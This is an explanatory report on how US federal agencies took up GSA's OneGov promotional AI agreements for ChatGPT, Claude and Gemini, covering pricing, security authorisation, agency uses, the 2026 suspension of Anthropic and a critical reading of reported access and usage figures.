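# How US federal agencies took up the OneGov AI agreements, and what came of it

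## What the agreements offered and how an agency takes one up

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole US federal government. In August 2025 it announced three agreements that let other federal agencies buy AI assistants at promotional prices: OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Anthropic's Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. The prices lasted roughly a year.

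All three agreements belong to OneGov, a programme GSA launched in April 2025 to have the government "act as one buyer for common IT needs" (*End of Year OneGov Update*, 2025). Before that, each agency mostly negotiated for itself, and GSA complained that agencies often paid different rates for identical software. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates a price with the manufacturer, and every agency can order at that price. By the end of 2025, GSA had concluded 19 such agreements, many of them for ordinary office and cloud software.

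Agencies place most of these orders through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as a long-term government-wide contract for buying commercial goods and services from pre-approved vendors. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule on 5 August 2025, one day before the first of the promotional deals. A listing allows agencies to buy a product but doesn't require them to.

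### The three offers

OpenAI's agreement came first, on 6 August. Under the terms GSA published, each participating agency would pay $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, with introductory training and "unlimited use of advanced models" for an additional 60 days. The reseller's terms, in Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, put those 60 days at the start of the year rather than the end. After them, Carahsoft offered credit packs for the advanced models as a paid add-on, so the $1 did not cover everything in the product for the whole year.

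On 12 August, Anthropic extended an offer to all three branches of government, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only the executive branch. GSA announced that an agency, congressional office or court could get both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government (a separate version for sensitive data) for $1 for up to a year, with technical support. GSA also promised "frontier models with continuous updates". According to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, however, the price covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models, not Opus, then Anthropic's most capable line, and within the executive branch it applied only to civilian agencies.

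Google's offer came on 21 August and had the broadest range of tools. For $0.47 per agency, GSA listed enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, ready-made AI agents and tools for employees to build their own. According to Carahsoft's *Google Cloud Gemini for Government Promotional Offer for U.S. Federal*, the standard set-up came with 1,000 users, and agencies could add more at no charge during the promotion. Agencies that continued afterwards would have to renew at a price per user.

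GSA has published two different prices for Claude. Its August 2025 release offered "Access for $1 Per Agency", but its offers page, *OneGov IT*, listed "$1 per User" as of August 2026. An agency of 10,000 people would pay $1 under the first price and $10,000 under the second. A July 2026 Anthropic help page described a third version, a "$1/month" offer for Claude for Government alone, without saying whether the price was per agency or per user. The original price was almost certainly per agency, because Carahsoft, which had the exclusive right to sell the deal, priced it per organisation on its website and in its August 2025 purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*. The later "per User" wording could be a mistake or a change of terms. All of these prices were far below Anthropic's list price for the same government product, which was $60 per person per month in July 2026.

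The end dates are messier, because GSA and its reseller gave different ones at different times.

| Offer | As announced, August 2025 | Reseller's terms | GSA buying page, February 2026 | OneGov offers page, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One year | 30 September 2026 | August 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Claude | Up to a full year | 10 August 2026, later 30 September | Not listed | 30 September 2026 |
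| Gemini | "Valid through 2026" | 30 September 2026 | September 2026 | 30 September 2026 |

This report treats 30 September 2026, the last day of the federal fiscal year, as the end date for all three deals. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported in August 2026 that they would expire the following month. GSA wrote that Gemini's price was valid "through 2026", which may have meant the fiscal year, but it has since listed that price until February 2027. Claude's offer may also have been interrupted, because GSA left it off the buying page in February.

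Because the end date was fixed, agencies that ordered late got less than a year. Carahsoft's terms for ChatGPT ended on 30 September regardless of when the customer started, so an agency that ordered in June 2026 got about four months.

Other AI vendors made OneGov deals. GSA's August 2026 offers page listed xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organisation and Perplexity's research assistant at $0.25 per agency, both until March 2027. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for the first year as part of a larger package of discounts, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to $1 billion in credits. Box, ServiceNow, SAP and Snowflake offered percentage discounts on software with AI features. Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* mentions Meta's deal, which covered its open-source models.

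### From order to use

Placing an order is relatively easy, but GSA tells agencies that even at a price of $1, they must follow part 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. They must obtain quotes and document that other sellers had a fair chance. Congress and the courts order through their own contracts.

The next consideration is security. FedRAMP is the federal programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for government data, at three levels (Low, Moderate and High) according to how much damage a breach could do. The three products began with very different FedRAMP statuses.

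ChatGPT Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation when GSA announced the deal. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported that it was only "in process" in September 2025. The FedRAMP marketplace, the programme's public register, lists ChatGPT Enterprise as certified on 9 January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate level on 27 April.

Claude came in two versions. Claude for Government had High authorisation from the start because it runs inside an environment that the software company Palantir had already taken through the authorisation process. Claude Enterprise still had no authorisation in autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*. The authorised version had fewer features. For example, agencies could not use it through a web browser or a phone.

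Google was in the best position because its cloud products already had High authorisation. But a company spokesperson told FedScoop that Google was still evaluating the compliance strategy for the new platform as a whole (*Google’s ‘Gemini for Government’ offers AI platform to federal agencies*).

Before using a product that FedRAMP has approved, each agency must grant its own authority to operate, which is a formal decision by one of its officials to accept the remaining risk. GSA advises agencies to build on authorisations that others have already granted, so that they do not repeat the work. An agency can also approve a product that FedRAMP has not yet cleared, so ChatGPT's lack of certification in 2025 made it harder to adopt but did not bar agencies from using it.

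The agency then needs its own rules. In its buying guide, *Buy SI* (GSA now writes "super intelligence" instead of AI), GSA tells buyers to settle what data employees may enter and where the vendor stores it, and to involve five officials, one each for information technology, AI, data, information security and privacy. Any of the five could presumably delay the process. GSA also recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results before a large purchase. This is sensible advice, but it is harder to follow when the offer has an expiry date.

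Setting up accounts also takes technical work. For example, an agency that deploys Gemini must put every component in a specially configured folder that enforces the security requirements, according to Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*.

Training is the last step, and the $1 covered only some of it. OpenAI gave federal employees an online community and introductory courses. Carahsoft sold structured courses, launch workshops and adoption tracking as extras, at prices that rose with the number of users.

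Global Government Forum's *US General Services Administration sets out AI ambitions for 2026* (2026) reports that GSA attributes the months of delay to authorisation, which it described as consistently slow and costly and as slowing AI adoption. For example, Carahsoft's promotional period for ChatGPT ran for 412 days from 14 August 2025, and 148 of them, more than a third, had passed before FedRAMP certified the product. Agencies willing to approve it on their own could start sooner, but those that waited for certification lost that time.

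On 12 August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers wrote to FedRAMP's board asking it to prioritize AI assistants, a request GSA (2025) described as urgent. Six days later FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast track. To qualify, a service needed a place on the MAS, the ability to meet the security requirements within two months, and either demand from at least five large agencies or the council's recommendation. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list and was scheduled to finish at the Low level by early November, so the January certification came about two months late. Several people told FedScoop that the low prices looked like an attempt to make agencies hurry their internal approvals.

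GSA's other remedy was USAi, a shared platform it opened in mid-August 2025 where agencies could try models from several vendors for free until September 2026. Josh Gruenbaum, then head of GSA's purchasing arm, said in the GSA release that employees could explore models there "prior to making procurement decisions". An agency could therefore test whether a chatbot was useful before ordering one, in an environment GSA had already secured, and USAi's dashboards would give it some usage data to back up its conclusion. An agency that then wanted the vendor's full product still had to order and authorise it.

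### What GSA and the companies promised

The August 2025 announcements described the agreements in sweeping terms. GSA wrote that putting the products on the MAS would "facilitate strong, widespread federal agency adoption", and it presented the Claude agreement as "empowering all federal employees". OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) promised that ChatGPT would be available to everyone who works in the executive branch, so that they could "spend less time on red tape and paperwork". Engadget's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to the executive branch workforce for $1* put that workforce at over two million civilian workers. Anthropic wrote in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) that it wanted federal workers to "fully harness" AI. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, wrote in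 *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (2025) of helping to "scale innovation, drive efficiency".

In these announcements, GSA and the companies set no numerical targets for use, such as a number of users, a share of the workforce or hours to be saved by a given date. The closest thing to a commitment was in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which required agencies to make sure that employees who could benefit from language models had access to them, whether or not they used them.

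GSA officials later described the purpose more modestly. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told a conference in 2026 that OneGov had given a "procurement pathway" to agencies that wanted to experiment on low-risk tasks and had had only "early, light contact" with the technology. A few hundred people trying out a chatbot would count as success by that standard, though they would be a tiny fraction of "all federal employees."

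### Five quantities

With no agreed target, officials and vendors have reported whatever figures they had, and the figures measure different things.

- An order is one purchase by one agency. Carahsoft's definition of an eligible ChatGPT buyer takes in whole departments as well as single boards and commissions, so one $1 order might cover fifty people or a hundred thousand.
- Access is the number of people whose agency has made a tool available to them. When GSA credits its AI agreements with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, the total can include people who have never opened the tool.
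- Active use is the number of people who used a tool in a stated period. Anthropic's statement in August 2025 that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used Claude daily is a figure of this kind, though that use predates the $1 offer.
- Results are changes in the work itself, such as time saved or errors avoided. OpenAI's announcement cited a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. They were not federal workers, and the pilot came before the federal deal.
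- Savings, in the purchasing sense, are the gap between a reference price and the price paid. At Anthropic's list price of $60 per person per month, a year of Claude for Government for 1,000 people comes to $720,000. An agency that paid $1 could report nearly all of that as saved, even if none of the thousand ever used it and even if it would never have bought the product at full price.

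## Which agencies adopted which tools, and for what work

GSA does not seem to have published a list of the agencies that ordered AI tools under OneGov. It came closest in May 2026, when Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, named the departments of Health and Human Services (HHS), Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State as examples. There were others, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*. Smeltzer did not say which department had ordered which product.

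The vendors have been just as vague. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned partnerships with "dozens of federal organizations", but OpenAI names none of them on its page for government customers. Anthropic did not answer FedScoop's question about its OneGov users, and Google sent only links to examples of use.

Most of the detail therefore comes from leaked emails, contracting notices and AI inventories, the public lists in which agencies disclose how they use AI. The inventories have large gaps. They leave out the Defense Department, national security uses and most research, and some don't name the vendor. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude,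 although about 100 of the department's engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code.

An agency that listed Claude did not necessarily order it through OneGov, because agencies could also get Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Palantir. In August 2026, Smeltzer said some agencies had also used the OneGov deals as a basis for negotiating their own contracts outside GSA, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

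### Health and Human Services

HHS is the best-documented case. In autumn 2025 it gave ChatGPT to all of its workers through the OneGov deal, without waiting for FedRAMP to certify the product.

HHS added Claude for Government as a second chatbot on 3 December. *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, by FedScoop reporter Madison Alder, quoted Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill's email to staff. He suggested they use either chatbot or "ask both and compare the responses", and told them there were "minimal restrictions" on the types of information they could enter. The email did not mention a contract, but FedScoop later identified HHS as one of the agencies that had taken Anthropic's $1 offer.

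The stated uses are mostly general office work. In October 2026, HHS said it still needed Claude for chat, drafting, summarisation and data analysis (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Some employees also used it for coding projects. By March 2026, HHS employees also had Gemini, though the department has not said how it bought the tool.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had a more specialised tool called Elsa, a platform that gave employees access to Claude and other models. One employee described using Claude there to review scientific studies, write regulatory documents and program in the statistical language R. The employee told NOTUS in March 2026 (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*) that the agency had been training reviewers to write prompts for an entire year. That training must have begun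 before the OneGov offer existed, so Elsa shouldn't count as a result of the offer.

On 8 June 2026, HHS asked companies for advice on a pilot for "power users", employees who needed more than a basic chatbot (Nextgov/FCW, *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’*, 2026). The pilot would have up to 1,000 participants, with an option to expand to 10,000. Participants would get unlimited use, at a fixed price, of advanced reasoning models, models that can handle very long documents, and agents.

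A formal solicitation followed, with proposals due on 2 July. According to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026), HHS planned to run pilots with several vendors at once and compare them before committing to a larger contract. It wanted a common unit of AI consumption to compare use across vendors that measure it differently. It also wanted new models on the day commercial customers got them, and vendors that could not do this had to explain why and give a date by which they could.

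HHS wrote that it needed to observe which features these employees used and for which work. Its whole workforce had been able to use ChatGPT for more than half a year by then, but apparently HHS still did not know. One likely reason is that the promotional deals restricted access to the most advanced models.

### Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had OneGov licences for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by June 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA seeks information on new AI interface and API for workforce*. But it said it was still "piloting tools" from several AI companies to judge their value. Its main chatbot, VA GPT, which it had developed with Microsoft, had 95,000 sign-ups and over 5,500 daily users.

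VA also told vendors what it might want from a future purchase. For example, an oncology clinician could look up drug interactions, a housing service manager could summarise regulations, and an engineer could get help with code. These examples were for companies preparing bids and did not describe how employees were using the OneGov tools.

In its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General identified a risk to patient safety, but the finding has little to do with OneGov. FedScoop reported that it concerned VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, so it is not evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

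There is very little information about Transportation beyond Smeltzer's remark. Anil Chaudhry, the department's senior AI adviser, told a conference in August 2026 that it was fine for a career employee to take "a little educated risk" with AI. That suggests a willingness to experiment, but Chaudhry did not name a tool or say how many people used one.

The State Department's known uses of these companies' models do not look like OneGov orders. Thousands of employees use StateChat, an internal chatbot for summarising, drafting and translating. It relies on Palantir's software and can run on models from different companies, including Claude until March 2026. The Bureau of Consular Affairs also gave Anthropic a purchase order in February 2026, but it was for $18,960, so it was clearly not the $1 deal, according to the figure in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts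 following Trump’s directive*. If Smeltzer was right to name State, the department presumably ordered something else.

### NASA, Treasury and the smaller users

NASA's procurement office has praised OneGov more warmly than most. Geoffrey Sage, who directs a division there, said in August 2026 that using OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value" and had helped NASA balance speed and cost. Sage also said NASA was using AI to reduce its contract-writing systems from three to one, but did not link that work to a particular OneGov product.

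NASA's 2025 inventory listed two chatbots based on Claude. The Goddard Space Flight Center was piloting one for editing documents and explaining code, and the Langley Research Center planned another for handling sensitive but unclassified information. It is unclear how NASA bought either.

NASA's most famous use of Claude was to help plan a drive on Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced the completed drive, its first planned by AI, in early 2026. Some summaries count this as OneGov adoption. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, for example, lists the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the national laboratories among the organisations that took up Claude under OneGov. This is wrong for Lawrence Livermore, whose use predates the offer, and there is no good evidence for the others. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* lists the Mars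 drive and the use of Claude at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley without attributing them to OneGov, which seems safer.

At the Treasury, the most common use was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had made Claude available across the agency for "summarization, drafting, and decision support", but only in a test environment. The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, wanted to automate analytical reports, charts and documentation. Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic, among several vendors, to summarise documents and generate content. None of these agencies seems to have said publicly whether it got its tools through OneGov.

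No order placed by Congress or the courts appears to be public, although Anthropic had extended its offer to both. The Defense Department has its own platform, GenAI.mil.

| Agency | Tool | Breadth | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | ChatGPT | Whole workforce, autumn 2025 | OneGov |
| HHS | Claude for Government | Whole workforce, December 2025 | OneGov |
| HHS | Gemini | Available to staff by March 2026 | Not public |
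| VA | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Pilots, as of June 2026 | OneGov |
| Transportation | Not public | Not public | OneGov, according to GSA |
| State | StateChat (Claude until March 2026) | Thousands of staff | Palantir's software |
| NASA | Two Claude chatbots | One pilot, one planned | Not public |
| Treasury | Mostly Claude Code | About 100 engineers | Not public |
| OPM | Claude | Test environment | Not public |
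| Lawrence Livermore | Claude | Laboratory-wide | Earlier than the OneGov offer |

USAi is not in the table because none of these agencies is known to have got its tool through it. Agencies may well have tried models on USAi first.

### The suspension of Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. A federal court in California ruled the order unlawful in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Defense Department's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

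Trump issued the order in a social media post, and its scope was ambiguous. He told all agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the technology, but also announced a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the post in full. The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows’* (2026) reported that nearly three weeks after the post, various agencies still had no formal guidance beyond it.

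The same day, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the MAS, and Josh Gruenbaum said that the OneGov deal was over. This may be why Claude was missing from GSA's buying page that month.

HHS acted almost as quickly. Its AI leaders received notice less than an hour after Trump's post, and thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their work. On Monday 2 March, HHS told staff that they could no longer log in to Claude and should use its other approved tools, ChatGPT and Gemini. In another email, it called the shutdown temporary and asked its divisions to identify alternatives but not to start replacing systems yet. The FDA kept Claude in Elsa for the time being while it prepared to make Gemini the main model.

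Elsewhere, the response depended on what people had been doing with Claude:

- The Treasury moved its engineers to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and began testing xAI's Grok.
- State switched StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026).
- OPM stopped shortly after the announcement, and the International Trade Administration also dropped Claude. Neither named a replacement.
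- The Federal Housing Finance Agency ended all use, along with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it oversees. The Secret Service stopped too.
- NASA chose the slower reading of the order and said it would meet the six-month deadline.
- The Energy Department was still reviewing its contracts in mid-March.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government from enforcing the order while the case continued. The injunction took effect a week later, and on 3 April GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring Anthropic to the position it held on 27 February, including its place on the MAS. The interruption lasted 35 days, from the President's post to GSA's reversal.

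The injunction did not require anyone to use Claude again. In her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Lin wrote that agencies could still take any lawful action open to them before the ban, such as the Defense Department's switch to other vendors. The department continued switching, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

HHS is the clearest case of an agency returning to Claude. TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* (2026) reported that its workers received emails saying their access had been restored, along with their old conversations and data. VA had a OneGov licence for Claude by June. For the other agencies, the main evidence is a status report that the government filed with the court on 6 April. According to Ralph Mayrell's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (2026), the government certified that agencies had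 withdrawn their restrictions and restored access. Restored access does not mean that people resumed using Claude, and Treasury, State, OPM and the International Trade Administration do not seem to have announced that they did.

By 1 May some agencies were testing Mythos, a powerful newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The $1 offer did not cover Mythos. In October Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) described how an unnamed federal security team had used the model to find and fix a serious vulnerability in about two days, after a test by humans had missed it the month before.

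### How deeply was Claude embedded?

The ban showed that much of the government could remove Claude without much difficulty. A Treasury spokesperson said that migration had "proceeded easily". OPM said that it was still taking its first steps with the tool and that stopping should not affect its work. State could change the model behind StateChat without taking away the chatbot, and a person familiar with the system told FedScoop that the episode showed State had been right to build it on several models. HHS had two other chatbots ready, at least one of them bought for $1. In this way, OneGov made it easier to drop a vendor, because an agency could afford to keep several.

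People who had built something with Claude lost more. An HHS leader told The Hill that employees had lost chats and code, and predicted "a ton of work" for agencies that had built whole systems on Anthropic's models. The FDA employee said that there was "no substitute" for Claude for serious scientific work and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort.

Both sets of statements need some discounting. The departments had a reason to make complying with the President's order sound painless, and the critics were anonymous and angry. The claim of lost work was also partly wrong, or at least premature. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that HHS told staff on the first day that it would preserve their history. HHS gave the conversations back in April, though employees did lose about five weeks of access.

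The ban also came early, when HHS had offered Claude to its whole workforce for less than three months and several of the other uses were still pilots or plans. Anthropic reported in October that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, but it did not give the starting number. HHS had told its employees in March to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead of Claude, but in October it announced that it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition, saying that only Claude could provide continuity for its existing deployment.

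## How many people have access, how many use the tools, and what was measured

GSA's main figure for the AI agreements is the number of people who have access to the tools. In May 2026, Birgit Smeltzer told a conference that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving "availability" to about 3.4 million people, Government Executive reported. By September, GSA had raised the number of people to roughly 3.5 million. It does not seem to have published how many of them opened one of the tools.

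Some reporters described access to the tools as use of them. FedScoop introduced an August article with the line "Millions of federal employees have been using" ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, although the article quoted Smeltzer correctly. The line may be roughly true if it includes Defense Department employees, but Smeltzer's figure doesn't support it.

The 120 orders cover 3.4 million people, an average of about 28,000 per order. Small boards and commissions employ far fewer people than that, so a few very large orders probably account for most of the total. If one order covered 3 million people, the other 119 would average about 3,400 each.

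The number of people with access is also a poor measure of demand when extra users are free, as they were with Gemini, because agencies then have no financial reason to limit accounts to people who want them.

The total is also larger than the executive branch's civilian workforce of just over two million, so GSA must be including military personnel or contractors, or counting some people more than once. For example, an HHS employee with both ChatGPT and Claude might count as two.

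### What the vendors reported

OpenAI has used the figure of 1 million for both users and people with access. In August 2026 a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local governments. In September OpenAI wrote that over 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Access is the safer reading, since all users have access but some people with access may not use the product. OpenAI did not give the federal share. It also wrote that its next agreement would expand access to about 23 million people, which seems to be the number of eligible government employees.

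Anthropic reported in October 2026 that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude. Like a count of orders, this doesn't show how many people used it. The company's other two figures are growth rates. Weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year.

Without a starting number, an eightfold increase could mean going from 500 weekly users to 4,000, or from 50,000 to 400,000. The starting date also matters because the ban on Claude came on the last Friday of February. A count from almost any week that month would predate the ban, so the eightfold increase would be growth beyond the earlier peak. But if Anthropic started from the very end of the month, some of the increase would just be people getting their accounts back.

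The 20-fold figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic did not specify whether "usage" means people, conversations or the amount of text processed. The year began around October 2025, before HHS gave Claude to its workforce, so the starting level was probably very low. Agencies can also get Claude through cloud providers, so some of the growth may be unrelated to the $1 offer.

Google does not seem to have published a total number of Gemini users in the federal government. Executive Gov's *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* describes a Google-sponsored survey of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers, in which close to 90 percent said that they had adopted AI or intended to. The survey measured managers' intentions, not how many people use Gemini.

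The closest thing to a Google user count comes from the Defense Department.

### Is the Defense Department in GSA's total?

The Defense Department launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, the same product Google had offered through OneGov. It made the platform available to all its civilian employees, contractors and military personnel. If GSA counts these people, they make up most of the people OneGov reaches.

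Whether the Department of War bought Gemini through OneGov is not public, and the evidence is mixed. The department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credited the White House's AI Action Plan and did not mention OneGov. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* traced the platform to a $200 million contract with the department.

On the other hand, TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview with the department's chief technology officer, gives the price as 47 cents per user. The OneGov price is also 47 cents, but per agency. Even an identical price would not settle the question, because Google could match the discount on other government contracts, according to Khalsa's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (2025), written for Carahsoft.

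The answer makes a huge difference to the civilian total:

| Assumption about GSA's 3.4 million | People outside the Defense Department |
|---|---|
| Includes a Defense workforce of 3 million | About 400,000 |
| Includes a Defense workforce of 3.5 million | None (Defense alone exceeds the total) |
| Excludes the Defense Department | 3.4 million |

The table lists two sizes for the Defense workforce because officials have used both. GSA's figure of 3.4 million, in the last row, exceeds the whole civilian workforce, so it looks implausible unless GSA counted many people more than once. OpenAI's figure also casts doubt on it. If about 1 million government employees at all levels have access to ChatGPT, well over 2 million of GSA's 3.4 million must have got something else, such as Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot.

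GSA's total therefore probably includes much of the Defense Department, and the agreements probably reached hundreds of thousands of people in other agencies rather than millions.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has the best usage data of any federal AI platform, but officials have described the data inconsistently. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform only on 31 August 2026. All earlier figures are therefore in effect counts of Gemini users.

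| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | Unique users in the first two months |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, apparently since launch |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| June | Over 1.6 million | People who had used it in the first six months |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, presumably since launch |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it |
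| 22 September | About 500,000 | People using it "pretty much every day" |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The February count comes from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the July count comes from Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

The 80,000 users cited in many reports on GenAI.mil were probably using older AI tools, with GenAI.mil itself starting from zero. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the figure as the number of people using GenAI.mil when it launched, but Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, was apparently talking about AI users in the department generally. Another official, James Mazol, dated the figure to the start of the second Trump administration and said these people were using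 "homebrew, bespoke models" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

Michael's claim of 1.5 million daily users is almost certainly wrong. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people were "using AI every day", but its headline omits "every day". The Department of War counted just over 1.6 million people who had ever used the platform in its first six months. If both numbers were right, more than nine in ten people who had tried GenAI.mil would have been using it daily.

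The number of prompts is also too low for 1.5 million people to have been using GenAI.mil every day. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May. That is about 44 prompts per person over five and a half months, or roughly two a week. At one prompt each per day, 1.5 million people would have reached 57 million in 38 days.

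Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users is more believable, though perhaps still too high. If those people had sent all 57 million prompts, each would have averaged about one per working day. Use may well have risen over the summer.

Two days after Mazol said that only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the latest figure of over 2 million weekly users. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since it matches the one from early July. The two officials may also have been counting different things, for example if the weekly count includes the same person once for each model.

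Half a million daily users would be about 17 percent of a workforce of 3 million. That is close to the 15 percent of US workers who told Gallup in the second quarter of 2026 that they used AI daily at work, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The comparison is rough because many military jobs involve little desk work, but it suggests that GenAI.mil brought the department roughly level with other employers. Michael also described the aim as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world".

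### Use at civilian agencies

There is much less data about civilian agencies. USAi, GSA's free testing platform, had attracted "several thousand" federal employees by May 2026, nine months after it opened. In June, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that it hosted more than 25 agencies and would add 16 more by the end of the year (Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say*). Several thousand people across 25 agencies is an average of a few hundred each, which is reasonable for a testing platform but is not mass adoption.

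Two agencies have reported high use by their staff. Lynch said that about 70 percent of GSA employees used AI regularly, up from around 15 percent at the start of the Trump administration. At OPM, more than 70 percent of staff used language models by September 2026, with four tools available (Jamison 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). But GSA buys software for other agencies and OPM sets their personnel policy, so both are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most agencies. Neither figure is specific to the OneGov products.

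A government-wide survey would be a better check, but OPM did not hold its annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey in 2025 (Government Executive, 2026). The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service surveyed more than 10,000 federal employees, but its survey was meant to replace OPM's general workforce poll, not to measure AI use.

Gallup found that 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at work, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (2026). The figure covers all levels of government, including state and local employees who had no access to the $1 deals. Gallup placed government workers in the middle range for AI adoption in late 2025, behind industries with more desk jobs.

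Official counts can also miss people who use AI without permission. In a Thomson Reuters study from July 2026, cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. Some of the growth in official use may therefore come from people moving from a personal chatbot to an approved one, which helps security but doesn't increase the number of people using AI.

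### What anyone measured

The most widely quoted result is GSA's claim of 900,000 hours saved. Lynch attributed about 400,000 of those hours to "just automation we've been able to unlock with technology" and another 500,000 to employees who proposed to eliminate or optimise parts of their work.

The first part may include ordinary automation as well as AI. The second part need not involve AI, since an employee can save time by persuading GSA to drop an unnecessary form. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* nevertheless credited AI with all 900,000 hours.

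It is unclear how GSA obtained either number. Lynch did not say whether the agency had timed tasks before and after employees began using the tools or had asked employees to estimate the time saved, or whether the hours were per year. GSA had set itself a goal of saving one million hours, which gave managers a reason to report high numbers.

Lynch did not attribute any of the hours to products GSA had bought at the promotional prices, so the share that involves OneGov tools is unknown and could be zero. GSA had its own chatbot, GSAi, before the promotional deals began, and later expanded it into USAi.

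The Defense Department has given examples instead of totals. Michael described an employee who could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He seems to have meant this as an illustration, and it leaves out the time needed to check the draft. The Next Web noted that the department had not disclosed error rates or any assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output. Fortune (2026) wrote that it was still unclear whether the work was any good.

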